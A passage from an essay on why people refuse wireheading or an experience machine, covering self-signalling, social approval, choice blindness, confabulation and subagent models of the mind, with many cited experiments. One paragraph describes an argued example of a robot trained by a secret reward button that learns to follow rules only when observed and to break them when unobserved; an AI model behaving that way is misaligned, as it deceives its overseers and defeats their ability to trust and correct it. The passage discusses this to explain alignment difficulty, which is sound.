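The 5 could arise as follows. Knowing for certain that she is devoted to her family and her work would be worth 10 to her, and she thinks there is an even chance that she is. Accepting the wire would convince her that she is not. If she took a refusal at face value, it would convince her that she is, so refusing would be worth 10 more than accepting. But she may suspect that she is refusing just to feel good about herself. Refusing would then leave her estimate at one half, and would still be worth 10 × 0.5 − 10 × 0, or 5, more than accepting.

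Recognising her own motive therefore weakens it but does not remove it. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec argue that this is why people keep making statements they hardly believe. The student could not reassure herself by saying she would finish, but if she had admitted she would not, she would have fully believed it.

In the best-known experiment on self-signalling, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky in 1984 asked people to hold a hand in cold water for as long as they could bear it. They then told some participants that people with an inborn, life-shortening heart condition tolerate cold better after exercise, and told others that such people tolerate it less well. After a minute on an exercise bike, everyone repeated the test, and most changed their times in the direction that indicated a healthy heart. This could not make their hearts healthier, so, like wireheads, they were improving a reading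 without changing what it measured.

The philosopher Alfred Mele accepts that these people tried to change their times and believed that they were not trying. He thinks a wish for good news explains both, without any part of the person intending to deceive another part. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that whatever changed the times must have registered both the natural tolerance and the faked one. The dispute matters little for the argument about wireheading, because on either view people can act to get good news about themselves without knowing that they are doing so. A minority admitted afterwards that they had tried to influence the test, and they were pessimistic about their hearts.

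In their own experiment, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec asked 85 Princeton students to classify 100 Korean characters as looking more male or more female. The students earned two cents each time they agreed with the majority of an earlier group. In a second round, they guessed the sex of each character before it appeared and then classified it again. Sometimes a student changed an earlier classification so that the guess looked correct. Students also sometimes changed a classification that their guess had matched, which gives a measure of ordinary inconsistency.

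When a $40 bonus depended on accurate classification, students made the flattering change on 18.3 per cent of trials and the other change on 11.7 per cent. When the bonus depended on accurate guessing, the figures were 23.4 and 8.6 per cent. Changing a classification could not make the guess more accurate and probably cost the student money. The experiment is good evidence that people will pay a little for private reassurance. However, the reassurance was about winning $40, so the experiment does not show how much people would give up to think well of their own characters.

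### What would reveal a signal

The figures from the example can show how a signalling refusal should respond to changes in the offer. Suppose 4 of the 5 points for refusing come from an audience and 1 from the woman herself. If the audience admired pleasure-seeking instead, the 4 would become −4.

| Offer | Accept | Refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wire, ordinary audience | 10 | 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 | Refuse |
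| Real wire, in private | 10 | 6 + 1 = 7 | Accept |
| Real wire, audience that admires pleasure-seeking | 10 | 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 | Accept |
| Imaginary wire, in private | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Refuse |

If all 5 points come from the woman herself, privacy changes nothing. Refusing a real wire is still worth 11 when she is alone.

The last row applies to surveys. Nobody receives anything by answering a question about an imaginary wire, so the 10 and the 6 do not apply, and even the smallest wish to think well of oneself is enough to determine the answer. A majority of refusals on anonymous forms is therefore evidence against deliberate insincerity but not against self-signalling.

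Real stakes should have the opposite effect. Even in front of an ordinary audience, a real wire worth 12 would be better than refusing, which is worth 11, and an ideal wire would be worth far more. The bad news about her character would also stop hurting as soon as the current came on. Signalling can therefore easily explain why people refuse an imaginary wire, but it could explain refusing a real one only if the good impression were worth more than a lifetime of bliss.

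### What researchers have tested

Weijers's students answered anonymously, so few of those who refused Nozick's machine can have been lying to impress him. But none of the surveys described earlier compared anonymous answers with public ones, so we cannot tell from them how many more people would refuse in front of friends.

Researchers could use a coin toss to give people more privacy. Each person tosses a coin in secret, says "accept" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. If 16 per cent would truly accept, as in Weijers's survey, about 58 per cent will say "accept" (the 50 per cent who toss heads, plus the 8 per cent who toss tails and would truly accept). A much higher figure would suggest that people had been hiding a wish for the machine even on anonymous forms. This method could not detect self-signalling, because the coin hides people's true answers from the researcher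 but not from themselves.

Studies of related questions show that audiences affect what people say about pleasure. People report more illegal drug use when they fill in a questionnaire themselves than when an interviewer asks. In 1990 Fritz Strack and colleagues found that people also reported greater well-being to an interviewer than on a written form, except when the interviewer had a severe disability. Participants presumably wanted to make a good impression on most interviewers but avoid seeming to boast to one with a disability.

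People who score high on tests of social desirability, the tendency to give answers that others approve of, also report more happiness. In 1991 Ed Diener and colleagues found the same link using measures of happiness that do not rely on self-report. They concluded that people with this trait probably are happier and do not just overstate their happiness.

These findings complicate the signalling explanation. If people exaggerate how happy they are, they cannot be ashamed of being happy. Perhaps they want to seem happy already, and accepting a wire would mean admitting that something is missing. Weijers found that people whose lives were going well refused more often, which fits this suggestion but fits equally well with the simpler view that they had more to lose.

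Nobody has offered healthy people a real wire. In other areas, people often say they would act more virtuously than they do. John List and Craig Gallet pooled experiments on this in 2001 and found that people overstated what they would pay for goods by a factor of about three when no money changed hands. If the same applies to refusals, fewer people would turn down a real wire than say they would. Synofzik's patient did turn down the strongest stimulation, but he did so in front of his doctors.

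There is also little evidence about audiences that admire pleasure-seeking. The members of the 2011 forum were not such an audience, and their pseudonyms did not make the discussion private, because regular members build up reputations under them. One participant had friends who would accept wireheading at once, though nobody knows whether they would say so in other company. muflax remarked that a convinced wirehead would not bother persuading anyone else. Public arguments about wireheading may therefore overrepresent people who refuse it.

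Self-signalling calls for other tests. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a study in which Ravi Dhar and Klaus Wertenbroch compared how much people would pay for virtuous goods, such as apples, and tempting ones, such as cookies. People paid relatively more for the virtuous goods when the selection included both kinds, which meant that choosing a virtuous good showed self-control. They paid relatively more for the tempting goods when every item was a temptation. A survey could similarly ask people to choose between a strong wire and a weak one, without letting them refuse both, since choosing the strong one would then be less embarrassing.

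Researchers could also remove the choice by asking people how they would feel if a lottery were about to decide whether they got a permanent wire. The model defines u as the satisfaction an outcome brings when the person hasn't chosen it, so someone who refuses the wire only because of what accepting would show about them should hope to win the lottery.

### Why anyone would believe a cheap refusal

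Signals usually persuade because they are hard to fake. For example, a peacock with a poor diet cannot grow a splendid tail. But anyone can refuse an imaginary wireheading machine, so refusing proves little, and it is hard to see why people would use it as a signal.

The self-signalling model suggests that people may refuse wireheading to avoid the impression that accepting would make. When everyone refuses, a refusal conveys almost no information, but an acceptance would still stand out. Similarly, guests thank their host after a bad meal because the host would notice if they didn't, even though the thanks convey little.

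Strangers are also easier to mislead than friends. A man who claims to despise easy pleasure will have trouble convincing flatmates who see him drink every night. People who know him can compare what he says about wireheading with how he treats his friends and his work, so a false refusal will impress them only if he lives as though it were true.

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that people prefer partners who would feel bad about cheating even if nobody could catch them. Someone who is honest only when it benefits them will cheat in that situation. Frank also argued that such feelings show in a person's face, voice and conduct, and are difficult to fake. In experiments he ran with colleagues, students who had talked for half an hour could predict better than chance which of them would cheat in a game. The surest way to look honest may therefore be to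 become honest and stay so in private.

The same argument applies to the wire. The most convincing way to look like someone who would not leave their friends for a machine is to care about those friends too much to leave. A man brought up to care in this way would refuse in public, in private and with real stakes. His refusal would look just like a preference, and there would be little point in insisting that he secretly wants the wire. Signalling might still explain how he came to have the preference, but it would no longer be a reason to doubt that he wants what he says he wants.

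### When approval is itself rewarding

Frank left open how a concern for reputation could turn into a sincere preference. Steven Byrnes suggested a mechanism in several posts from late 2025. In *Social drives 1*, he divides the brain's social rewards into four kinds and calls one of them Approval Reward. It makes people feel good when someone they like or admire seems pleased with them, and bad when that person seems displeased. The philosophical paper *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* similarly argues that approval and disapproval have reinforced and punished behaviour since early in human history.

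Byrnes thinks that imagining approval also produces some of this reward. When somebody important to him praised one of his posts, he noticed that he wanted to reread it at once. He concluded that he was picturing that person reading each paragraph and liking it. He would not be surprised if most people turned their attention to how they appear to others thousands of times a day, usually without noticing.

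Such rewards could make a refusal sincere. A woman who imagines having a wire pictures herself lying in a room with a current in her head, partly as her friends would see her. The picture immediately feels bad. She has experienced years of approval and disapproval but never the wire, so reinforcement has given her strong learned values for the first two and none for the wire. If she says she does not want it, she is correctly reporting how the idea feels to her.

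Byrnes also has an account of why the refusal feels like a person's own and not a rule imposed by others. In his example, a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. He will come to regard the activity his friends admire as what he really wants, and the one they laugh at as a bad habit or a result of restlessness. Byrnes expects this division to predict what people would change about themselves with drugs or therapy. Having a wire fitted is a change of that kind, so social approval should influence it even more than it influences an ordinary choice of pleasure.

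*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* contrasts people with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever the robot seems to follow the rules. The paper argues that the robot would learn only to want its owner to notice it following the rules, and would break them when unobserved. It suggests that people behave differently because their reward depends partly on their own thoughts, which they cannot hide from their own brains. They can therefore feel proud of a refusal that nobody else hears about.

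Unlike Trivers, Byrnes rejects the idea of an evolved instinct for self-deception as implausible given how the brain works. On his account, approval has shaped what the woman wants, just as the taste of sweets shaped what she wanted as a child, and she is not hiding a wish for the wire from herself.

The theory is speculative, and Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has yet identified the groups of neurons deep in the brain to which he attributes Approval Reward. One reader also asked why people punish those who break harmless norms. Mocking would-be wireheads wins approval only if onlookers already take mockery as a sign of what the mocker values, and the theory did not explain how onlookers learned to see it that way. Byrnes answered that people get angry at those who make their lives worse, whether or not others approve. Onlookers learn from this that anger shows what a person values, and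 people can then gain approval by being angry at the right targets. The reader found this plausible.

The theory also leads to different predictions about audiences. A teenager may ignore a disapproving teacher but copy an admired seventeen-year-old who is absent. Putting different strangers in front of a respondent might therefore not change their answer, even if approval were the only cause of the refusal. Under the theory, someone who spent years among friends who admired wireheads would gradually come to want a wire and feel that the wish was their own.

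Privacy should have only a weak effect at first. Byrnes compares breaking a norm in complete secrecy to sitting on a sealed box that contains a giant spider, where knowing that the spider cannot escape does not immediately remove the anxiety. He also thinks sociopaths feel little or no Approval Reward but enjoy food and other ordinary pleasures as much as anyone. If he is right, and imagined disapproval is what makes the wire unattractive, sociopaths should accept it more often than other people, even on an anonymous form.

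## Refusal as a mistake about one's own mind

People can refuse wireheading without caring how the refusal looks, even to themselves, and still be wrong about their own minds. muflax suspected that many refusers were wrong about theirs, and offered mistaken introspection alongside signalling as an explanation. But introspection can go wrong in several ways, and in most of them the person still doesn't want to wirehead.

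### What a refuser could be wrong about

Suppose a man turns down a job in Oslo. He may be wrong about what he wants, and would sign the contract at once if someone handed it to him. He may be wrong about why he doesn't want the job, blaming the dark winters when he is really avoiding a former colleague who works there. Or he may be wrong about how the job would feel, expecting to be lonely when he would soon have friends.

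Only the man who would sign wants the job. The man avoiding his former colleague doesn't want it, even though his explanation is false. The man who expects to be lonely doesn't want it either, though he might if he knew Oslo better.

The claim that refusers really want the wire therefore requires them to be wrong about what they want. muflax's evidence was mostly about reasons. muflax was convinced that the mind makes up reasons after the fact, and so generally ignored what people say about why they act. But someone can ignore a refuser's reasons and still believe that the refuser doesn't want the wire.

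One participant in the 2011 discussion suggested that people want whatever they would predict doing if they knew themselves perfectly. By this definition, someone who refuses wireheading is wrong about what she wants if she would say yes to a surgeon who was ready to operate. The definition is more useful than equating wants with what people sincerely say they want, which would mean people could never be wrong about what they want.

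### Real choices with made-up reasons

muflax thought that confabulation was easiest to see in split-brain patients, whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to control epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested one of these patients, known as P.S. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain and a snow scene to the right half, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. P.S. explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of his brain, which controls speech, had not received the picture of the snow.

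Gazzaniga's hypothesis, as NEJM Clinician summarises it, is that an "interpreter" in the left frontal cortex tries to make sense of things, even for the wrong reasons. In this case the choice was sensible, because a shovel does go with snow, but the reason given for it was wrong.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that healthy people also have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. About 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the one on the far left. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and almost everyone denied that it could have affected them.

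Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people explain a choice, they work out what would plausibly cause someone to make it. A man who says he left a party because of the noise is relying on a general belief that noise drives people away. He may be right, but an outsider could have made the same guess. Wanting to stay in contact with reality is a plausible reason for refusing wireheading, so on this theory people would give that reason whether or not it influenced their choice.

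Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the theory never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. They reanalysed one of Nisbett's experiments and found clear evidence that participants had access to what had influenced them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that sceptics who cite the stocking experiment have misidentified what introspection is supposed to detect. A shopper may know that she chose the right-hand pair because it seemed softer, without knowing that its position made it seem softer.

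Even on the sceptics' reading, the study does not suggest that the shoppers secretly preferred the pair on the left. Similarly, a man might refuse the wire because of status quo bias and sincerely say that he refused because he values truth. He would be wrong about the cause of his refusal, but he would still not want the wire.

### Defending a choice one never made

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) called the legacy of the 1977 article mixed, because it was cited constantly but no experimental programme had continued its work. They had invented a method to fill this gap. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three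 times with each participant, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. They detected at most 26 per cent of swaps, including those they mentioned only afterwards. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some participants justified their choice by a feature that only the wrong face had, as if someone who had picked a blonde said she liked the dark hair. Others described the face they had chosen, praising the woman's smile when the woman in the picture they were holding looked solemn.

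Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. In 2012 the same group used a similar trick on a survey of moral opinions, which is closer to a questionnaire about wireheading. They secretly reversed two statements that 160 people had just rated, then asked them to explain their answers. Of the participants, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said minutes before.

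If a student who has just refused Nozick's machine could be led to defend accepting it, his refusal would be weak evidence of a settled preference and equally weak evidence of a hidden wish for the machine. He might have had no firm view until someone asked.

However, people who say nothing about a swap may have noticed it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a computer while measuring participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. They then explained the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs.

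| | Colour photographs (41 people) | Black-and-white faces (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps mentioned at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unmentioned swaps identified afterwards | 83% | 29% |

Participants' pupils widened at swapped pictures even when they did not mention the swap. Ten people in the first experiment never mentioned a swap, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had made up reasons for the pictures they were given. They were playing along rather than confabulating, because they did not believe what they were saying.

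This weakens the case for choice blindness but does not remove it. With black-and-white faces, like those in many earlier experiments, people later failed to identify most of the swaps they had not mentioned. Grassi and colleagues also acknowledge that memory and guesswork affect what people say afterwards, and that their results may not fully apply to experiments with card tricks. Petter Johansson had already answered the worry that people noticed swaps without mentioning them. In 2005 he told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the original experiment confirmed the effect was real.

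People can also overlook a swap without losing track of their preferences. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate the likeability of 20 faces on a ten-point scale, then showed them three ratings altered by three points. Participants missed about 41 per cent of the alterations. But when told that some ratings were false and asked for the originals, they gave the altered figure in only 3 per cent of trials.

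### How accurately people report what moves them

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether people know how much weight they give each attribute of an option, such as a flat's size, price or noise, when they choose. Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. They also had a separate group study another person's choices and guess that person's weights, with payment for accuracy.

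For each participant, the researchers calculated the correlation between reported and estimated weights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes and 0.57 with films. Observers averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so people knew more about their own reasons than an outsider could guess. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for the experiments with homes, and only three had predicted 0.80 or higher.

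Some participants had an easy task because they chose by a single attribute and only had to name it. Excluding them lowers the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified the right method from six possibilities, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues also explain why earlier studies found less self-knowledge. Many of those studies assumed that everyone weighs every attribute and adds up the results, but only 40 per cent of the new participants did so. Under the old method, someone who looked only at price, and said so, would have seemed to lack self-knowledge.

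Farber (2026), a student thesis, found much less self-knowledge about food. In the study, 471 people each made 27 choices between foods with nine attributes. Only 12.9 per cent named as most important the attribute that their choices suggested, compared with about 11 per cent expected from guessing. But 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights, and Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations suggested they needed that many. Some of the apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in estimating what people cared about, rather than in what people reported.

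Neither study closely resembles an offer of wireheading. Participants saw the homes in neat tables and were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, and few people are ashamed of what they want in a home. The results still count against muflax's policy of ignoring all verbal reasons, since people often know a good deal about why they choose as they do. Dismissing the reasons people give for refusing wireheading therefore requires a specific argument that they are wrong about their reasons in this case.

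### Misjudging a feeling in advance

People also mispredict how future events will feel. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after being granted or denied tenure. On a seven-point scale, they expected to be about two and a half points happier during the first five years if they got tenure than if they didn't. Among people who had already been through the decision, those who got tenure were only about half a point happier than those who were denied it.

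Gilbert and Wilson concluded that people underestimate how well they recover from bad events, and other studies found that people overestimate how long good events will please them. Part of the error may come from asking people two different questions. In 2012 Linda Levine and colleagues pointed out that people typically predict how they will feel about an event, but researchers later ask how they feel in general, when they may not be thinking about the event. In their experiments, predictions were more accurate when both questions were about the event. Gilbert and Wilson disputed this interpretation.

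The pleasure of an ideal wire is supposed never to fade, unlike most pleasures. A person who has learned that the joy of a new car wears off may expect the same of a wire and so underestimate it. This mistake would support Wei Dai's doubts about refusals by people who have never felt a wire.

Studies of drug users suggest that people also misjudge how much they will want something. In 2008 Michael Sayette and colleagues asked smokers how much money they would need to delay smoking for a few minutes at a later session, when they would be craving a cigarette. Smokers who were not craving when they answered named too low a price and asked for more at the later session. Those who were already craving did not make this mistake. *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals* notes in passing the opposite error, in which smokers who were craving overestimated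 how much they would want cigarettes in future.

In 2007 Gary Badger and colleagues asked 13 people taking buprenorphine, an opioid medicine, for heroin addiction how much they valued an extra dose to take five days later. Participants typically valued it at about $60 if they answered just before their regular dose and $35 if they answered just after it, although their state that day would not affect how they felt five days later. *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving* found a related effect in patients taking methadone, also an opioid. The patients generally bid less for items they associated with drugs, but this reluctance weakened when their craving was stronger.

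Someone who refuses wireheading without having tried it may underestimate how strongly she would crave it afterwards. Learning this would hardly persuade her to accept, because a craving she cannot control is a reason to refuse. Her refusal could be a mistake by her own standards only if she underestimated how much she would enjoy wireheading and thought that enough enjoyment would make up for what she would lose.

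Some people refuse wireheading without misjudging how it would make them feel. One participant in 2011 expected to be content wireheading for the rest of their life, but preferred to turn it down and make art. A better forecast would not change this person's mind, since they already expected to be content.

### Wanting something while denying it

There is much less evidence that people can be wrong about what they want than that they can be wrong about why they want it. Some of it comes from older experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed. In one, volunteers agreed to a second round of electric shocks. Some had heard that the research was very important, and others that the experimenter was merely curious. Those who heard the weaker reason learned faster during the second round and their skin reacted less to the shocks, as if the shocks hurt them less, but they did not report significantly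 less pain. In another experiment, people afraid of snakes heard a fake recording of their heartbeat, which stayed steady while they looked at pictures of snakes. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did, but reported no less fear.

If reports of fear and pain were accurate, the people who acted least afraid should have reported the least fear. Nisbett and Wilson knew of two studies that had checked, and both found no correlation. They wrote to the other researchers, three of whom still had their data, and the correlation was close to zero in all three cases.

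The reports may have been accurate, though, and the behaviour may have changed for some other reason. A man may step closer to a snake because he thinks he ought to be calm, while feeling as frightened as before. Some of the theory behind these experiments has also become less secure. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people who freely choose to argue against their own opinion will change it more than people who are told to argue against it. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues tested this with nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories and found no such difference.

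People sometimes turn down what they wanted moments before. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that participants rejected with very high confidence outcomes they had wanted, if they had reached them by the wrong action. The rejection then changed their later preferences. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) describe earlier research with the reverse result, in which people who received an option they had rejected came to like it more. Participants had only just seen these options, so it is not surprising that their preferences changed easily. A refusal to give up one's family and work permanently ought to be more stable.

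Better evidence comes from people's predictions of their own conduct. In a study published in 2000, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students at Cornell University whether they would buy a daffodil at a coming charity sale. Eighty-three per cent said they would, but only 43 per cent did. So at least 40 in every 100 students, or about 70 per cent of those who bought none, had wrongly predicted that they would buy one. Some may have wanted to and forgotten, but others were probably wrong about what they would choose, and the error made them look better than they were.

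If people overrate their resistance to pleasure as these students overrated their generosity, many refusers would accept a real wire, and so would want it in the sense defined earlier. But giving a few coins to charity is a much smaller choice than giving up everything else for bliss, and no experiment has shown people making this mistake about a choice that large.

### What a refusal is worth as evidence

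In the 2011 argument about the paperclip machine, muflax's opponent offered his own refusal as evidence that humans care about more than reward. He argued, "My beliefs about my desires are surely correlated with my desires," and asked whether people were so inaccurate about themselves that they were no more likely to be right than wrong.

He was correct, but a correlation can be very weak. Suppose that 95 per cent of people who don't want the wire say no, and that 70 per cent of people who do want it also say no. If it was an even bet beforehand whether a particular woman wanted the wire, the chance that she doesn't want it, given that she says no, is

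(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.825 ≈ 0.58

Her refusal raises the probability that she doesn't want the wire from 50 to about 58 per cent. It would be much stronger evidence if few people who wanted the wire denied wanting it.

| Share of those who want the wire but say no | Chance that a refuser doesn't want it |
|---|---|
| 95% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 40% | 70% |
| 20% | 83% |
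| 5% | 95% |

Under the original assumptions, accepting the wire would be stronger evidence of what someone wants than refusing it. Only 5 per cent of those who don't want the wire would accept it, compared with 30 per cent of those who do, so there is about an 86 per cent probability that someone who accepted would want it.

The answer also depends on how likely one thought it was, before the woman refused, that she doesn't want the wire. Someone who thinks reinforcement makes nearly everyone want it might put that chance at only 10 per cent. With an error rate of 70 per cent, her refusal raises this to 13 per cent. The same refusal would raise an initial estimate of 90 per cent to 92 per cent. The two sides in 2011 could therefore agree that a refusal is evidence and still disagree almost as much as before.

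A large number of refusals does not solve this problem, because everyone may be making the same mistake. In Weijers's survey, 84 per cent of students refused Nozick's machine. Suppose that 95 per cent of those who don't want the machine refuse it. If 70 per cent of those who want it also refuse, then about 44 per cent of the students wanted it. If only 20 per cent of those who want it refuse, then about 15 per cent did. Surveying a million people would give a more precise refusal rate but would not show which of these error rates is right.

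Nobody has measured that error rate for a wire or an experience machine. The daffodil sale shows that a rate of 70 per cent is not absurd when one answer is more flattering. But people who want something usually say so when they have no reason to hide it, and the participants choosing homes and films could describe what mattered to them quite accurately. So it seems more reasonable to start from a low error rate and raise it only on specific evidence that people want the wire but deny it.

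### Information, experience and attention

Another participant in 2011 asked whether people would change their minds about wireheading once they had learned all the relevant neuroscience, psychology and moral argument. Researchers could try a modest version of this by asking people whether they would accept a wire and how pleasant they expect it to be, showing them what patients with electrodes have reported, and then asking both questions again. If people refuse because they underestimate the pleasure, those whose forecasts rise most should be the most likely to switch to accepting. If forecasts rise and hardly anyone switches, poor forecasting does not explain the refusals.

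If people who refuse the wire changed their minds, that would not prove that they had wanted it all along. The man who turned down the job in Oslo starts to want it only when he learns that he would have friends there. Likewise, a woman who accepts a wire after reading about it may have started to want it because of what she read.

Letting people try a wire would improve their forecasts more than any description, but it might also give them a new craving. Researchers could tell these effects apart by recording how much pleasure people expect beforehand and how much they feel during the trial. If a woman felt far more than she expected and still accepts the wire long after the current has stopped, she may have corrected a mistake. If she felt what she expected and now wants to go back to the wire, the trial has probably changed what she wants. Synofzik's patient found the strongest setting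 too much and preferred a lower one, which suggests that people who have tried stimulation will not always want the maximum.

Better conditions for introspection could also change people's answers, but asking them to think harder about their reasons may make those answers less reliable. In 1993 Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home. Those who first had to write down why they liked or disliked each poster were more likely to pick a humorous one over a reproduction of a painting, and were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later. Perhaps they chose the poster that was easiest to justify. Truth and friendship are easier to defend in writing than bliss, so a survey that asks for reasons first could produce refusals that people would not otherwise give.

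Morris and colleagues' method avoids this by asking for the choices first. Researchers could offer people a long series of choices between imaginary lives that differ in pleasure, friendship, achievement and contact with reality, and only then ask how much each had mattered. Someone who says that reality matters most but repeatedly gives it up for a little more pleasure is wrong about her reasons, and may also be wrong about the wire. If her report matches her choices, and is more accurate than the descriptions of observers who study the same choices, there is little reason to tell her that she has misread her own mind.

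## Refusal as the outcome of conflicting preferences

A person can describe her own mind accurately and still have conflicting preferences about wireheading. She may say sincerely that she would never have a wire fitted, but after a miserable week, with the switch in front of her, she might turn it on and mean that too. If one part of her wants the wire and another doesn't, her refusal is sincere, but it comes only from the part that controlled her speech when someone asked.

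Several models divide the mind like this. They disagree about where the division lies, and about which part would want the wire.

### Conscious and unconscious goals

Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009) describes a simplified person made up of two subagents. The unconscious one has fixed goals (health, sex, status and power) but cannot move the body. It influences the conscious one by giving it pleasure and pain and by changing its goals. The conscious subagent decides what to do and say. It wants pleasure, dislikes pain and pursues whatever other goals the unconscious one has given it. For example, a man may love number theory because his unconscious subagent expects mathematics to bring him status. Later he may suddenly feel that mathematics is a waste of time and go into politics, unaware that his unconscious subagent changed his goals because politics offered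 a better route to status.

In Wei Dai's toy model, a person likes pleasure but refuses wireheading and can't quite say why. The unconscious subagent gives the conscious one an aversion to wireheading because a wirehead has little chance of sex, status or power. The conscious subagent would accept if it had only its own pleasure to consider. muflax, by contrast, suspected that a hidden wish for reward lay behind the spoken refusal.

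The model holds only if the unconscious can predict how wireheading would affect someone's career. One of Wei Dai's readers doubted that any part of the mind manages pleasure and pain so shrewdly. If one did, it could switch off pain whenever that was useful, and torture wouldn't hurt. The reader thought an obsession with mathematics was more likely to come from a general tendency to become absorbed in whatever one's society encourages, which once helped people learn skills as different as digging and whaling. People could pick up an aversion to wireheading in a similar way, from years of warnings about drugs.

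Wei Dai's model left out akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgement. Alexander (2010), in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, revised the model to include it. In his version, the unconscious part controls the body, and the conscious part is like a public relations agency that believes its own statements. If someone's words never matched his actions, other people and his own conscious part would soon notice, so the unconscious part lets the conscious part act on its principles when this requires little sacrifice. Alexander once crossed a street to avoid a beggar, which makes little sense if he simply wanted to give money or simply wanted to keep it. By crossing, he kept both the money and his belief that he was compassionate.

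On this model, the conscious part can safely answer a question about an imaginary wire, while the unconscious part would decide about a real one. If the unconscious part pursues status and survival, it should refuse too, because a wire provides neither. It would accept only if it pursues the rewarding feelings that usually come with them. In that case, the model still relies on premise 2, that a mind formed by reinforcement seeks reward, but applies it to the unconscious part instead of the whole person.

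One of Alexander's readers objected that some people are conscious of their selfish goals and even talk about them in public. The 16 per cent of Weijers's students who openly chose the machine may be like this. Alexander told another reader that, if his theory is right, the reasons people give should be only loosely related to their decisions and should often come after them. The people who chose between homes in a study by Morris and colleagues described their reasons much more accurately than the theory predicts. But a preference for a quiet flat reveals little about anyone's character, so the conscious part would have had nothing to hide.

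### The planner and the doer

In 1981 the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin modelled a person as one planner, who cares about the person's whole life, and a series of doers, each of whom exists for a single period and cares only about enjoying it. They compared the planner to the owner of a firm and the doers to its managers. The planner can't act directly, but can make a temptation less enjoyable for a doer, for instance through guilt, or take the temptation away.

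Suppose a man has ten periods left to live. A drug would give him 10 points of enjoyment now and reduce his enjoyment by 2 in each of the nine periods that follow. The current doer sees a gain of 10 and wants the drug. The planner adds up all ten periods, gets 10 − 18 = −8, and refuses. When the man answers a survey about the drug, he has nothing to enjoy yet, so he answers as a planner.

*Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (Sotala, 2019) describes a model with more parts, in which a planning subagent looks for the best thing to do and "protectors" block anything that resembles a past disaster. In Sotala's example, a boy called Eric learns at home that disagreeing with people is dangerous. When he is an adult, one protector makes him agree to too many requests, so a second keeps him away from people who might ask for something. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted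 and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse.

Sotala suggests that subagents compete by sending bids to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. The winning bid suppresses the others. For example, a man's hunger keeps him at a restaurant table until a velociraptor comes through the window. His fear then outbids his hunger, and he runs. Protectors' bids get more weight than most because the mind gives a high priority to avoiding disaster.

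A protector against addiction might therefore block a wire however pleasant the planning subagent expected it to be. One participant in the discussion of *why no wireheading* similarly proposed that people resist films, good food and novels every day because they would run out of money or feel guilty about achieving nothing, and that they don't believe promises that a wire has no long-term consequences. If this is right, people who have watched a relative become addicted should refuse more often than others who expect the same pleasure.

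Sotala also quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, who once kept himself awake at work by imagining that a rival was about to solve his problem. Minsky thought that people need such tricks because no part of the mind can directly switch another on or off. A species that could switch off hunger or pain would soon die out. A wire is such a switch, and would give one part of the mind a power that Minsky believed evolution had prevented any part from having.

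### Refusing in advance and giving in on the spot

A person can refuse something in advance and accept it later without learning anything new in between. This happens if she values delayed rewards by the formula

V = A / (1 + D)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the number of steps until it arrives, and V is what it is worth to her now. Suppose she can have either a reward of 10 or a reward of 18 that arrives one step later.

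| When she chooses | Value of the 10 | Value of the 18 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps before the smaller reward | 10/6 = 1.67 | 18/7 = 2.57 | Larger |
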